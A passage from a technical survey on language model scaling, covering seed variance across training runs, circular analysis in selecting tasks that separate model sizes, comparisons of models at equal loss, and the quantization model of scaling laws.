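Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output head, which turns the final vector into token probabilities, to random values. They then trained all the parameters further on mixtures of news text and practice questions for MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture, though the appendix gives 20 for some results.

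When 5 per cent of the mixture was MMLU questions, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero. At 10 per cent they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring 25 per cent or higher. Above 20 per cent, all of them scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better even with the 10 per cent mixture. The smaller model's two groups also appeared in the distribution of MMLU loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that this distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of overall training loss had only one peak, so the split was not visible in it.

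A score near zero is far worse than guessing and means the model was not giving answers in the required form. Much of the split therefore comes from relearning the multiple-choice format, one of the task demands that Hu and Frank studied. The experiment is weaker evidence about the model's knowledge of the subjects.

Replacing one layer and the output head is also only a partial imitation of a new training run. All the runs of a given size started with the same pretrained earlier layers, so they differed only in how they relearned the replaced parts. Complete retraining could produce more variation, because everything starts from random values, or less, because it lasts much longer. The smaller model's further training took two passes through the data and the larger model's took five, so the difference between them is not purely an effect of size.

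A grammar experiment with complete training avoids these problems, though the models were small and the sentences artificial. Models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main auxiliary. Only the second is correct for English, and the test used sentences where the rules give different answers. With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70 per cent. With six layers, most reached 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule. A single six-layer run could therefore score much higher or much lower than a three-layer one.

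The best evidence from ordinary language models comes from the copying task, on which Baherwani and colleagues found the same kind of split among the smaller Pythia models. It is still unclear how common such splits are in models with many billions of parameters.

### Circular analysis

In neuroscience, using the same data to choose what to study and to measure it is called circular analysis, or double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues found the problem in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. Another 20 gave too little information to judge. The researchers did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or may not have affected the main claim.

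One of their examples shows how large the distortion can be. People in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was alive or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the recordings to select the points in one brain region that responded differently to at least two conditions. They then divided the recordings into a training half and a test half, so the test half had already influenced the selection. A simple classifier could tell both the kind of object and the judgement people were making with over 90 per cent accuracy, and it did just as well when random numbers replaced the recordings. When the researchers selected the points without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object was about 75 per cent, still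 significantly above chance.

Selecting with a strict significance test does not remove the bias either. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected points where A exceeded D, properly correcting for the number of tests. The selected region then appeared significantly more active in A than in B in 20 of 100 simulations, when a correct test at that level would give about 5. Points were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their activity in A, and the same noise then inflated every other comparison with A.

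The same bias affects comparisons of language models. If a researcher picks tasks because one run of a 410-million-parameter model beats one run of a 14-million-parameter model, any luck in the larger model's answers will also inflate its lead over a 70-million-parameter model on those tasks. Rescoring the same answers with a continuous measure can show that the gap does not depend on the scoring rule, but the new scores are affected by the same luck, so they aren't an independent measurement.

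Sorting tasks by the small model's score causes a related error. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study that groups neurons by their activity before a treatment and then finds that the quiet ones became more active. Some of them were quiet only by chance and would have become more active even without the treatment. Similarly, a small model's lowest-scoring tasks include some where it was unlucky, so a larger model will seem to help most on those tasks.

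Selection can also mislead when every measurement is accurate. Suppose a researcher picks the ten tasks with the sharpest gains, finds that an attention head in the larger model explains each of them, and concludes that larger models improve by acquiring such heads. All ten explanations may be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. One would expect a skill that depends on a single component to improve sharply, so picking the sharpest gains favours such skills and leaves out tasks that improve gradually, perhaps through many small changes.

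A convincing explanation of a gap is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-imaging methods found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. A researcher who looks for a mechanism only in tasks with a large gap can't know whether the same methods would have found one in any task.

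### Confirming a gap

A search can avoid most of these errors by keeping the data that pick a task separate from the data that measure it:

1. Before the search, fix the score, the test format and the smallest gap that would be of interest. Keep a list of every task searched.
2. Split each task's questions into two halves at random, keeping questions about the same passage together. Pick tasks by their gap on one half.
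3. Measure the gap on the other half, and report that figure.
4. Repeat the measurement with new training runs of both sizes, leaving out the runs that picked the task. Report each run's score as well as the average.
5. Repeat it in a second model family.
6. Choose control tasks with a similar format and difficulty but no gap, and look for the proposed mechanism there too.
7. Report how many tasks the search covered and how many failed each step.

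The split works well for the two guessing models. With 50 questions in each half, the ten largest gaps on the first half would average about 18 points. The gaps on those same ten tasks would average about zero on the second half, with a standard error of 3 points.

Splitting the questions leaves fewer in each half, so the noise in each gap grows by a factor of 1.4. Averaging the results over many different splits makes better use of the data, as long as the selection is redone from scratch for each split. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this approach to evaluate prompts in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. In each split, they use one part of the questions to weight the candidate prompts and the other to measure how well the weighted set performs. The result describes the selection rule as a whole rather than one winning prompt. For tasks that separate larger and smaller models, the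 equivalent would be the average gap, on fresh questions, of the tasks that a search tends to pick.

Splitting the questions cannot replace new training runs. If the larger model learned by chance a skill that half of its possible runs would miss, it will do well on both halves of the questions. The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Suppose all three runs of the larger model succeed on a task and all three of the smaller one fail. If size made no difference, all three successes would still come from the larger model 1 time in 20. With five runs of each, that falls to 1 in 252. With the PolyPythias runs, this check takes little compute for small models.

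Testing a second model family guards against accidents that every run of the first shares, such as a learning rate poorly suited to one model size. The gap may appear at a different size in the second family, so the researcher should test several sizes before concluding that it failed to replicate.

Control tasks are needed to show that a mechanism explains the gap between the models. If disabling an attention head found only in the larger model hurts performance on the control tasks as much as on the separating tasks, the head may matter for performance in general without explaining why the models differ on the separating tasks.

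Models with many billions of parameters are often trained only once at each size. A researcher can still measure the gap between two such models on fresh questions, but the result may not hold for other models of the same sizes. Even two runs per size would allow a broader claim. Zhong and colleagues needed only two pretrained models of each size to show that larger BERT models do worse on some questions, although two would not have been enough to identify those questions with confidence.

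## Telling the effect of size from the effect of training

A performance gap between a larger and a smaller model can persist on new questions and in new training runs even when size has little to do with it. If the smaller model's training recipe includes less text or worse text, the smaller model will have the same disadvantage in every new run.

### Why published models rarely differ in size alone

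Developers usually change several things at once between one model and the next, most obviously the amount of training text. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, although it took less compute to train. They attribute this to more training tokens and better filtering of the text.

The choice of training text matters even when the amount stays the same. The two versions of OpenLLaMA, an openly released series of models, differ only in their training data. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured both versions' loss on C4, a public collection of web pages. The second version began to beat chance on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, at a higher C4 loss than the first did.

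Some training data also resemble the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) that the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 mixed instruction data into pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly based on benchmark results. A "base" model, supposedly trained only to predict the next token of general text, may therefore have had a lot of practice at answering questions.

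Distillation and post-training also complicate comparisons. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so the small model's score partly reflects the larger one's training. Post-training is any training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, and it can change how a model answers without changing its size.

Training small and large models with the same recipe may still favour the larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A recipe that hasn't been carefully tuned is therefore more likely to be poor for the small model, and better settings would remove part of the gap.

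### Comparing models at equal loss

Researchers with access to checkpoints can choose what to hold equal when comparing models, and the choice can reverse the result. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested checkpoints from six OPT models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, with two worked examples in each prompt. The models had 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

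| Held equal | Average accuracy on the 74 tasks |
|---|---|
| Training tokens | Larger models do better |
| Training compute | Smaller models do better, except the smallest |
| Loss on held-out text | Models of different sizes do about equally well |

An equal-loss comparison gives the same test to a small model late in training and a large one early in training, at points where both have the same loss. Under the scaling law fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with a billion parameters has a loss of about 2.31 after 300 billion tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach that loss after about 25 billion. If both then score the same on a task, size helps with that task only by lowering the loss. If the larger model does better, size has some further effect.

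Xia and colleagues first made this comparison on ordinary text, using about 102,000 tokens from old books. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and could class about 60 per cent of the tokens as already learned, still improving or getting worse over the rest of training. The larger models had also learned the tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model learned early, which were mostly function words and punctuation. Tokens that were getting worse in the smaller model got worse at first in the larger models, then improved.

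The curves for different model sizes largely overlapped when plotted against overall perplexity. The main exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model on the tokens it was getting worse at predicting during its own training run. This may partly be a selection effect, since the researchers chose those tokens based on that run.

Xia and colleagues also picked 12 BIG-bench tasks with steady gains and 6 with sudden ones, using the linearity and breakthroughness scores. They had to check the curves by eye too, because the formulas alone were not reliable enough. Accuracy on the 6 tasks rose steeply once perplexity on held-out text fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1). Around the same point, the perplexities of correct and incorrect options, which had been falling together, began to separate in the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters. Scores on single tasks fluctuated a lot, but they mostly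 rose gradually during training and were similar across model sizes at the same perplexity. The evidence comes from one model family and from multiple-choice questions, and an average over 74 tasks can hide differences on some of them.

### Loss thresholds

Du and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they trained their own models on a fixed mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They tested a checkpoint every 43 billion tokens on 12 datasets, six in English and six in Chinese. On each dataset, the results for all three sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against training loss.

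On eight datasets, scores improved from the beginning. The other four had a threshold near a loss of 2.2: MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold also held under continuous scores.

Checkpoints from the middle of a run are imperfect substitutes for finished models, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which improves the loss. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models to completion, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their results again fell largely on common curves. But all 28 models stayed near chance on the four harder tests, so their results don't show whether models of different sizes perform equally once they pass the threshold.

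A loss threshold can look like a size threshold if every model sees the same amount of text. Rearranging the scaling law gives the smallest model that reaches a loss T after D tokens:

N = (A / (T − L0 − B/D^b))^(1/a)

With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues and a threshold of 2.2, the results are:

| Training tokens | Smallest model that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 300 billion | 2.8 billion parameters |
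| 3 trillion | 1.3 billion |
| Unlimited | 0.8 billion |

The numbers are only illustrative, because the constants and the threshold come from different text and tokenizers. They show how an ability could seem to require 2.8 billion parameters when a model half that size would acquire it with more training. Size still matters even if models with equal loss perform equally well, because, if the formula holds, models below 0.8 billion parameters never reach the threshold, however much text they train on.

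### When equal loss does not give equal performance

The relationship depends on using the same training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that models with similar losses on the same pretraining data also have similar losses on many test sets, even when their architectures are very different. The pattern can fail when the training data differ, as it did for the two versions of OpenLLaMA. Du and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shin and colleagues in which lower perplexity did not always mean better performance when the training text changed.

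Training settings can also make pretraining loss a less reliable predictor of performance on later tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models of the same family, size and amount of training data that differed only in weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. Some had similar pretraining losses but performed differently on later tasks. In three of the five groups, some models with a lower loss did worse than models with a higher loss.

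Chance can also make models with similar overall loss differ in skill. When Zhao and colleagues retrained small Qwen models, the models formed two groups by their loss on MMLU questions but only one by overall loss. Average loss is too coarse to show whether a particular run has acquired a particular skill.

None of these results shows that size matters apart from loss, since size was not what differed. The best evidence that it does comes from Xia and colleagues, who generated text by subtracting the next-token probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter model from those of a 125-million-parameter one. The text was grammatical but often made little sense. Models with the same perplexity on ordinary text had different perplexities on this text, depending on their size. But the method was designed to find text on which models of different sizes differ, so such differences may be rare in other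 text. Du and colleagues found one exception in published data, where LLaMA with 65 billion parameters did worse early in training than smaller models at the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published curves caused this.

Comparing a larger and a smaller model at equal loss is therefore a good first check on a separating task, but one pair of checkpoints is not enough. Researchers should train both models on the same data, repeat the comparison with several seeds, and compare scores on the task itself instead of an average over many tasks.

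### Finetuning as a test for hidden ability

A small model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because ordinary prompting does not bring the ability out. Finetuning (further training on examples of the task) can help distinguish the two cases. If the model still fails after plenty of examples, it probably lacks something the task requires. Success is harder to interpret, because the examples may have taught the ability from scratch.

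Snell and colleagues finetuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They described the scores with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, B is the score before that rise, and A is the number of percentage points gained per unit drop in loss below E. If B is 25 per cent, A is 80 and E is 1.9, a model with a loss of 2.0 scores 25 per cent. If finetuning moves E to 2.1, the same model scores 33 per cent.

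Finetuning moved E towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further. Models of all three sizes gained equally from finetuning when they had the same loss. Part of the gain was trivial, since always giving the most common answer in the training examples scores 2.6 per cent on GSM8K. MMLU has no proper training set, so the researchers finetuned on its test questions and tested on its validation questions. They say they do not know whether finetuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one.

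Finetuning can also even out differences in how much models have practiced a task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then finetuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

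To check the explanation, they finetuned only some of the older models, which recreated the original gaps. Newer models had no advantage on two tests scored by the probability of each answer, but the newer models did better when the questions were rewritten as multiple choice with all the options listed. Practice with the format evidently accounts for much of the newer models' lead on MMLU. After finetuning, scores still rose steadily with compute, but they began to rise at smaller model sizes. A small model's chance-level score on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that it knows none of the material.

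To interpret a model's success, we need a control that has had no pretraining. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) included one in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. They trained four models from scratch on Wikipedia text and tested whether the models could identify who did what to whom in a sentence. In the "frozen" condition, they kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only the token vectors and a simple output layer. The random control was the same except that its layers had never been trained. In the third condition, they finetuned everything. They report F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, averaged over five seeds.

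| Parameters, excluding token vectors | Random layers | Frozen pretrained layers | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Even the smallest model learned something useful in pretraining, since its frozen layers beat random ones by 12 points. But finetuning widened the gap between the smallest and largest models from 8 to 21 points. If the smallest model's only problem had been failing to use what it learned in pretraining, we would expect finetuning to narrow the gap.

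The study cannot show why larger models gained more. They may have learned more about sentence structure in pretraining, or they may just have had more parameters to adjust during finetuning. Fully finetuning a model of each size from random parameters would help separate these explanations, but the study's control with random parameters kept its layers fixed. The results also don't contradict those of Snell and colleagues, who compared models at equal loss, because the models here presumably had different losses.

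### How separating tasks expire

As training improves, smaller models learn to do what once required larger ones. MMLU is an example. Most of its subjects are on Wei's 2022 list because Chinchilla did well on them at 70 billion parameters but not at 7 billion. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU as a whole. The paper does not name the models, and an even smaller model might match the 2023 one.

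The runs by Du and colleagues show a similar change at a single size. Their 6-billion-parameter models stayed near chance on MMLU when trained on up to 250 billion tokens, but the one trained on 3 trillion passed the threshold. The claim that a task needs a certain model size therefore no longer holds once the training recipe changes. A large model trained with the new recipe may still beat a small one trained the same way, at least until both get nearly everything right.

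Some researchers have tried to measure how fast the size needed for a given score is falling. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) uses capability density, or ability per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) gives a doubling time for density of about 3.3 months, from a fit to 29 open base models, and Li gives about 3.5 months. At either rate, the size needed would fall roughly tenfold in a year.

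A doubling every 3.5 months seems too fast for MMLU. The required size would fall about 1,250-fold in three years, so a 56-million-parameter model would match the 70-billion-parameter one from 2023. Li's example implies only a tenfold fall over about the same period, although it may not describe the best small model available. Density also rises when developers train small models on more text or on data that resemble the benchmarks, so it measures progress in training as a whole, not just better use of parameters.

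Recall of obscure facts may be an exception. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as when a little-known institution was founded. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy for a given size rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which was not significantly different from zero. The densing law predicts about 15 points a year. The proposed reason is that a model can't work out an arbitrary date from other knowledge and has to store it, which uses some of its limited capacity.

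This fits the finding that larger models have their greatest advantage on rare words. But Li removed questions that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered correctly, which exaggerates how closely scores follow model strength. It is unclear how this affects the trend over time. If the result holds up, tasks that depend on rare facts should keep separating models by size for longer than tasks like reading comprehension or arithmetic.

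### Carrying results from small models to large ones

Lourie and colleagues asked whether experiments on very small models can predict the results of larger ones. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 hyperparameter configurations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 its predictions were accurate. How they counted parameters mattered little.

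They conclude that small models are useful for experiments if researchers tune them thoroughly. They are more cautious about predicting exact losses, because small errors grow when a fitted curve extends far beyond the data. They recommend looking for patterns that change consistently with size. For example, their small experiments showed that placing normalization layers before attention and MLP blocks works better as models grow, a question the field had taken years to settle.

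The largest model in these experiments was still small, and the training data stayed fixed. The experiments also predict loss, and Lourie and colleagues assume that equal loss means equal ability. Performance on a particular task is harder to predict, and they cite earlier work in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably.

Snell and colleagues tried to predict the loss at which a model begins to succeed at a task. They finetuned 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the starting point as

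E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which models begin to improve without finetuning. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the loss at which the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to improve. The method worked up to about four times the training compute in advance on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice on the other two tasks.

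They also predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at around 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. The prediction assumes LLaMA 2's training data, which reportedly was not optimised for code, so a much smaller model trained on more code could succeed without proving the method wrong.

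## Why small models fail to learn rare tasks

If the scaling law holds, there is some part of the training text on which a small model will never match a much larger one, however long it trains. The law doesn't predict which part, but most explanations start from frequency. Some skills help a model predict far more tokens than others do, so a model with limited capacity lowers its average loss most by learning the skills that are needed most often.

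### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assumed that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. They made three assumptions about them:

- A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
- Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network gets further down the same list.
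- The frequencies at which quanta help with prediction follow a power law. The quantum in place k on the list helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1).

Suppose that each token requires one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on that token by a fixed amount Δ. A network with the first n quanta still has the higher loss on every token that requires one of the others. Its loss is therefore above the floor by

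Δ × (p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …) ≈ constant × n^−α

where p(k) is the frequency of quantum k. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. This is the size term of the scaling law. It shrinks slowly because a model with ten times the parameters has room for ten times as many quanta, but the additional ones are rare.

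The amount of training text limits learning in a similar way. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a quantum, it learns only the quanta that appear at least that many times in the D training tokens. The excess loss then falls as D^−(α/(α+1)).

Under the quantization model, the size exponent of 0.348 that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted implies a data exponent of 0.348/1.348, or 0.258, but their fit gives 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network starts to learn some skills when it has finished learning others. This makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to published results, though the paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

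### Looking for quanta in real models

Michaud and colleagues first tried artificial data that fit their assumptions. Each input was a string of bits. The position of a 1 in the first part of the string showed which of 500 subtasks applied, and the answer was whether the sum of three particular bits, out of another 100, was odd or even. Each subtask used a different set of three, and the subtask frequencies followed a power law. Networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons learned more subtasks as they got wider, roughly in order of frequency. The error on each subtask dropped at a certain network size, while the average loss fell smoothly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) later derived the scaling laws, including their constants, for a simplified model of this task.

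The results for language models were less clear-cut. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. They call these tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. Most tokens improved at several sizes, and they call these polygenic, meaning that many quanta would each lower the loss a little. Similarly, benchmark tasks may have high breakthroughness when their quanta are close together on the list, and improve gradually when their quanta are spread along it.

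But a theory that can explain both sudden and gradual improvement is hard to refute. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation for most tokens. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

Michaud and colleagues used gradients to find individual quanta. The gradient for a token lists how much the loss on that token would change with a small change to each parameter. If a model uses the same machinery to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, then clustered the tokens by the angles between their gradients. Many of the 400 clusters made sense. One contained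 different numbers that each continued a sequence, such as the next number in a numbered list. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, usually predicted for the same reason each time.

The cluster sizes are weak evidence for the theory. If quanta follow the power law, a plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of −(α+1) on logarithmic axes. Michaud and colleagues expected −1.08, based on an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, and measured −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That exponent appears to come from a fit without a loss floor, even though their formula has one. With the exponent of 0.348 from Besiroglu and colleagues, the expected slope would be −1.35, which fits the measurement equally well. The clustering also puts each token in one group, although most tokens seem to depend on several quanta.

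### What later work has found

The most detailed test on ordinary text comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained more than 110 models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters and tracked the loss on individual tokens. They described each token's loss with an S-shaped curve:

loss = final level + drop × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−s(t − τ)))]

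Here t is the training step, τ is the step in the middle of the drop, and s is the drop's steepness. The drops had similar shapes, but their timing varied widely. Many tokens improved early and progressively fewer improved later, roughly following a power law. Wang and colleagues reproduced how fast the overall loss fell by giving every token the same average drop and keeping only the differences in timing. The same method worked when they used the amount of data or model size instead of training steps.

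They also compared three runs with different seeds. In the examples they show, the loss on a given token fell at similar times in all three, which makes it less likely that such drops are noise. As a further check, they gave more weight to documents with many tokens that were due to improve in the next stretch of training, and validation loss fell 11 per cent faster.

These results support the idea that a smooth average hides many separate events, but they are weaker evidence for discrete skills. The S-shaped curve has a single drop by construction, and that drop can be wide or narrow. A good fit shows when most of the improvement on a token happened, but not that it was sudden or came from one skill. In the comparison across model sizes, every model was trained on only 10 billion tokens, so the results cannot show what small models would fail to learn after much longer training.

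Other work disputes parts of the theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, which supports the third assumption, but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the theory usually treats skills as independent, although some build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The order in which models learn skills would then depend on prerequisites as well as frequency.

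A power law may not require quanta. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted the data exponent from two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. The formula had no adjustable constants and closely matched the results of training GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two datasets. It covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance, so it does not explain what larger models gain from their size.

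In the original theory, parameters and data each set a separate limit on how many quanta a model learns. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to training that repeats a limited amount of text many times, where parameters and data jointly set the limit. Repeating the text adds no examples of skills missing from it, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text there is.

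### When rare facts become worth storing

The quantization model assumes that a small network uses its limited capacity for the most frequent skills. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of this. The researchers mixed 320,000 short, invented biographies into web text, trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, and then tested them on details such as a person's birthplace or employer. With a fixed share of biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then quickly rose above 60 per cent. Raising the share allowed smaller models to learn the biographies.

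More training did not remove the threshold. The model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 20 per cent of the training mixture. Gu and colleagues trained it for 16 times as long, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. The same model began to learn the biographies when their share was above 30 per cent.

Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity minimises its average loss by putting each unit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. The first units used for web text lower the loss a lot, and each further unit lowers it less. In a large enough model, the next unit lowers the loss more by storing a biography than by improving predictions of web text. All the biographies are equally frequent, so they become worth storing at about the same model size, and accuracy jumps.

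The comparison suggests that making each fact more frequent would be an easy remedy. When Gu and colleagues kept only a random subset of the biographies and repeated each one more often, models trained at low mixing ratios memorized more biographies in total than when trained on the full set. A similar threshold appeared when the models had to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so the threshold is not limited to memorized facts.

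The knapsack comparison describes the best use of a model's capacity, but it does not explain how training arrives at that use or why thousands of repetitions have no lasting effect on a small model. *Why Larger Models Learn More*, by Huang and colleagues, proposes a mechanism.

### How far more data can take a small model

Part of a larger model's advantage would disappear if the smaller model trained on more text, and Huang and colleagues argue that the rest would not. The Chinchilla formula shows where the boundary lies. Compute-optimal training divides a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens so that the loss is as low as possible. The best division keeps the data term at a/b times the size term, so a larger model with N parameters has an excess loss of (1 + a/b) × A/N^a. A smaller model with n parameters and unlimited text has an excess loss of A/n^a. The smaller model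 can therefore never catch up if

N/n > (1 + a/b)^(1/a)

With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the right-hand side is 6.8. A compute-optimal model with a billion parameters would train on about 23 billion tokens, and any model with more than about 146 million parameters could eventually match it. If the larger model trained on 300 billion tokens instead, the smaller one would need about 400 million parameters.

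Huang and colleagues use two different exponents in their argument, 0.46 for unlimited data and 0.34 for compute-optimal training. The exponents are equal in their starting formula, but their conclusion still holds for models that differ enough in size.

### Which features a small model keeps

To find out what the smaller model misses, Huang and colleagues studied a simple network that learned up to 32 regression tasks at once. Each task had its own frequency and required its own set of features, which are directions in the input. A feature's variance is how much it contributes to the task's answers. The network compressed 1,024 input numbers into N numbers, where N is the network's width. All the tasks shared these N numbers, and each task had a separate decoder that used them to compute the answer.

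If the compressed numbers leave out a feature, the loss on that task rises by the feature's variance, and the average loss rises by

utility = frequency of the task × variance of the feature

Huang and colleagues prove that a network that stores mixtures of features can do no better than one that keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task has a frequency of 0.92 and a rare one 0.08, and each has three features with variances of 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The features' utilities are 0.92, 0.23 and 0.102 for the common task, and 0.08, 0.02 and 0.009 for the rare one.

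| Width | Feature added | Loss on common task | Loss on rare task | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, first | 0.361 | 1.361 | 0.441 |
| 2 | Common, second | 0.111 | 1.361 | 0.211 |
| 3 | Common, third | 0 | 1.361 | 0.109 |
| 4 | Rare, first | 0 | 0.361 | 0.029 |
| 5 | Rare, second | 0 | 0.111 | 0.009 |
| 6 | Rare, third | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network learns nothing about the rare task until it has a width of 4. At that width, the loss on the rare task falls by almost three quarters, while the average loss falls by only 0.08. A network with a width of 3 could solve the rare task perfectly if it trained on nothing else, but when it trains on both tasks, it uses all its capacity for the common one.

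Including more examples of the rare task in training can substitute for a larger network. If the rare task made up more than 10 per cent of the examples, its first feature would have a higher utility than the common task's third feature, and a network of width 3 would keep the rare task's feature. Above 20 per cent, a width of 2 would be enough.

Complex tasks are at a disadvantage too. Huang and colleagues call a task complex if its variance is spread over many features. If the rare task had the same total variance spread evenly over 12 features, each would have a utility of only 0.009, and the network would need a width of 15 to keep them all. A complex task can therefore need a wider network than a simpler task that is less frequent.

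Trained networks followed the rule closely. In one test with 32 tasks that each required a single feature, the network began to learn the fifth most frequent task at a width of about 5, the tenth at about 10, and so on. When Huang and colleagues extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the networks still did no better on the tasks that did not fit than a guess based on the average answer.

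### Learning and forgetting

Training makes small updates that each lower the loss on one batch of examples, so a batch that includes a rare task pushes even a small network towards learning it. Huang and colleagues argue that later batches undo this progress, an effect they call gradient interference.

Their simplest example has a single neuron and two tasks. The neuron can point in the direction that solves the common task, in a perpendicular direction that solves the rare one, or somewhere in between. An example of the rare task turns it by a small angle away from the common direction. Each example of the common task then turns it part of the way back. After G of these, the remaining angle is about

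(1 − 2η)^G × the original angle

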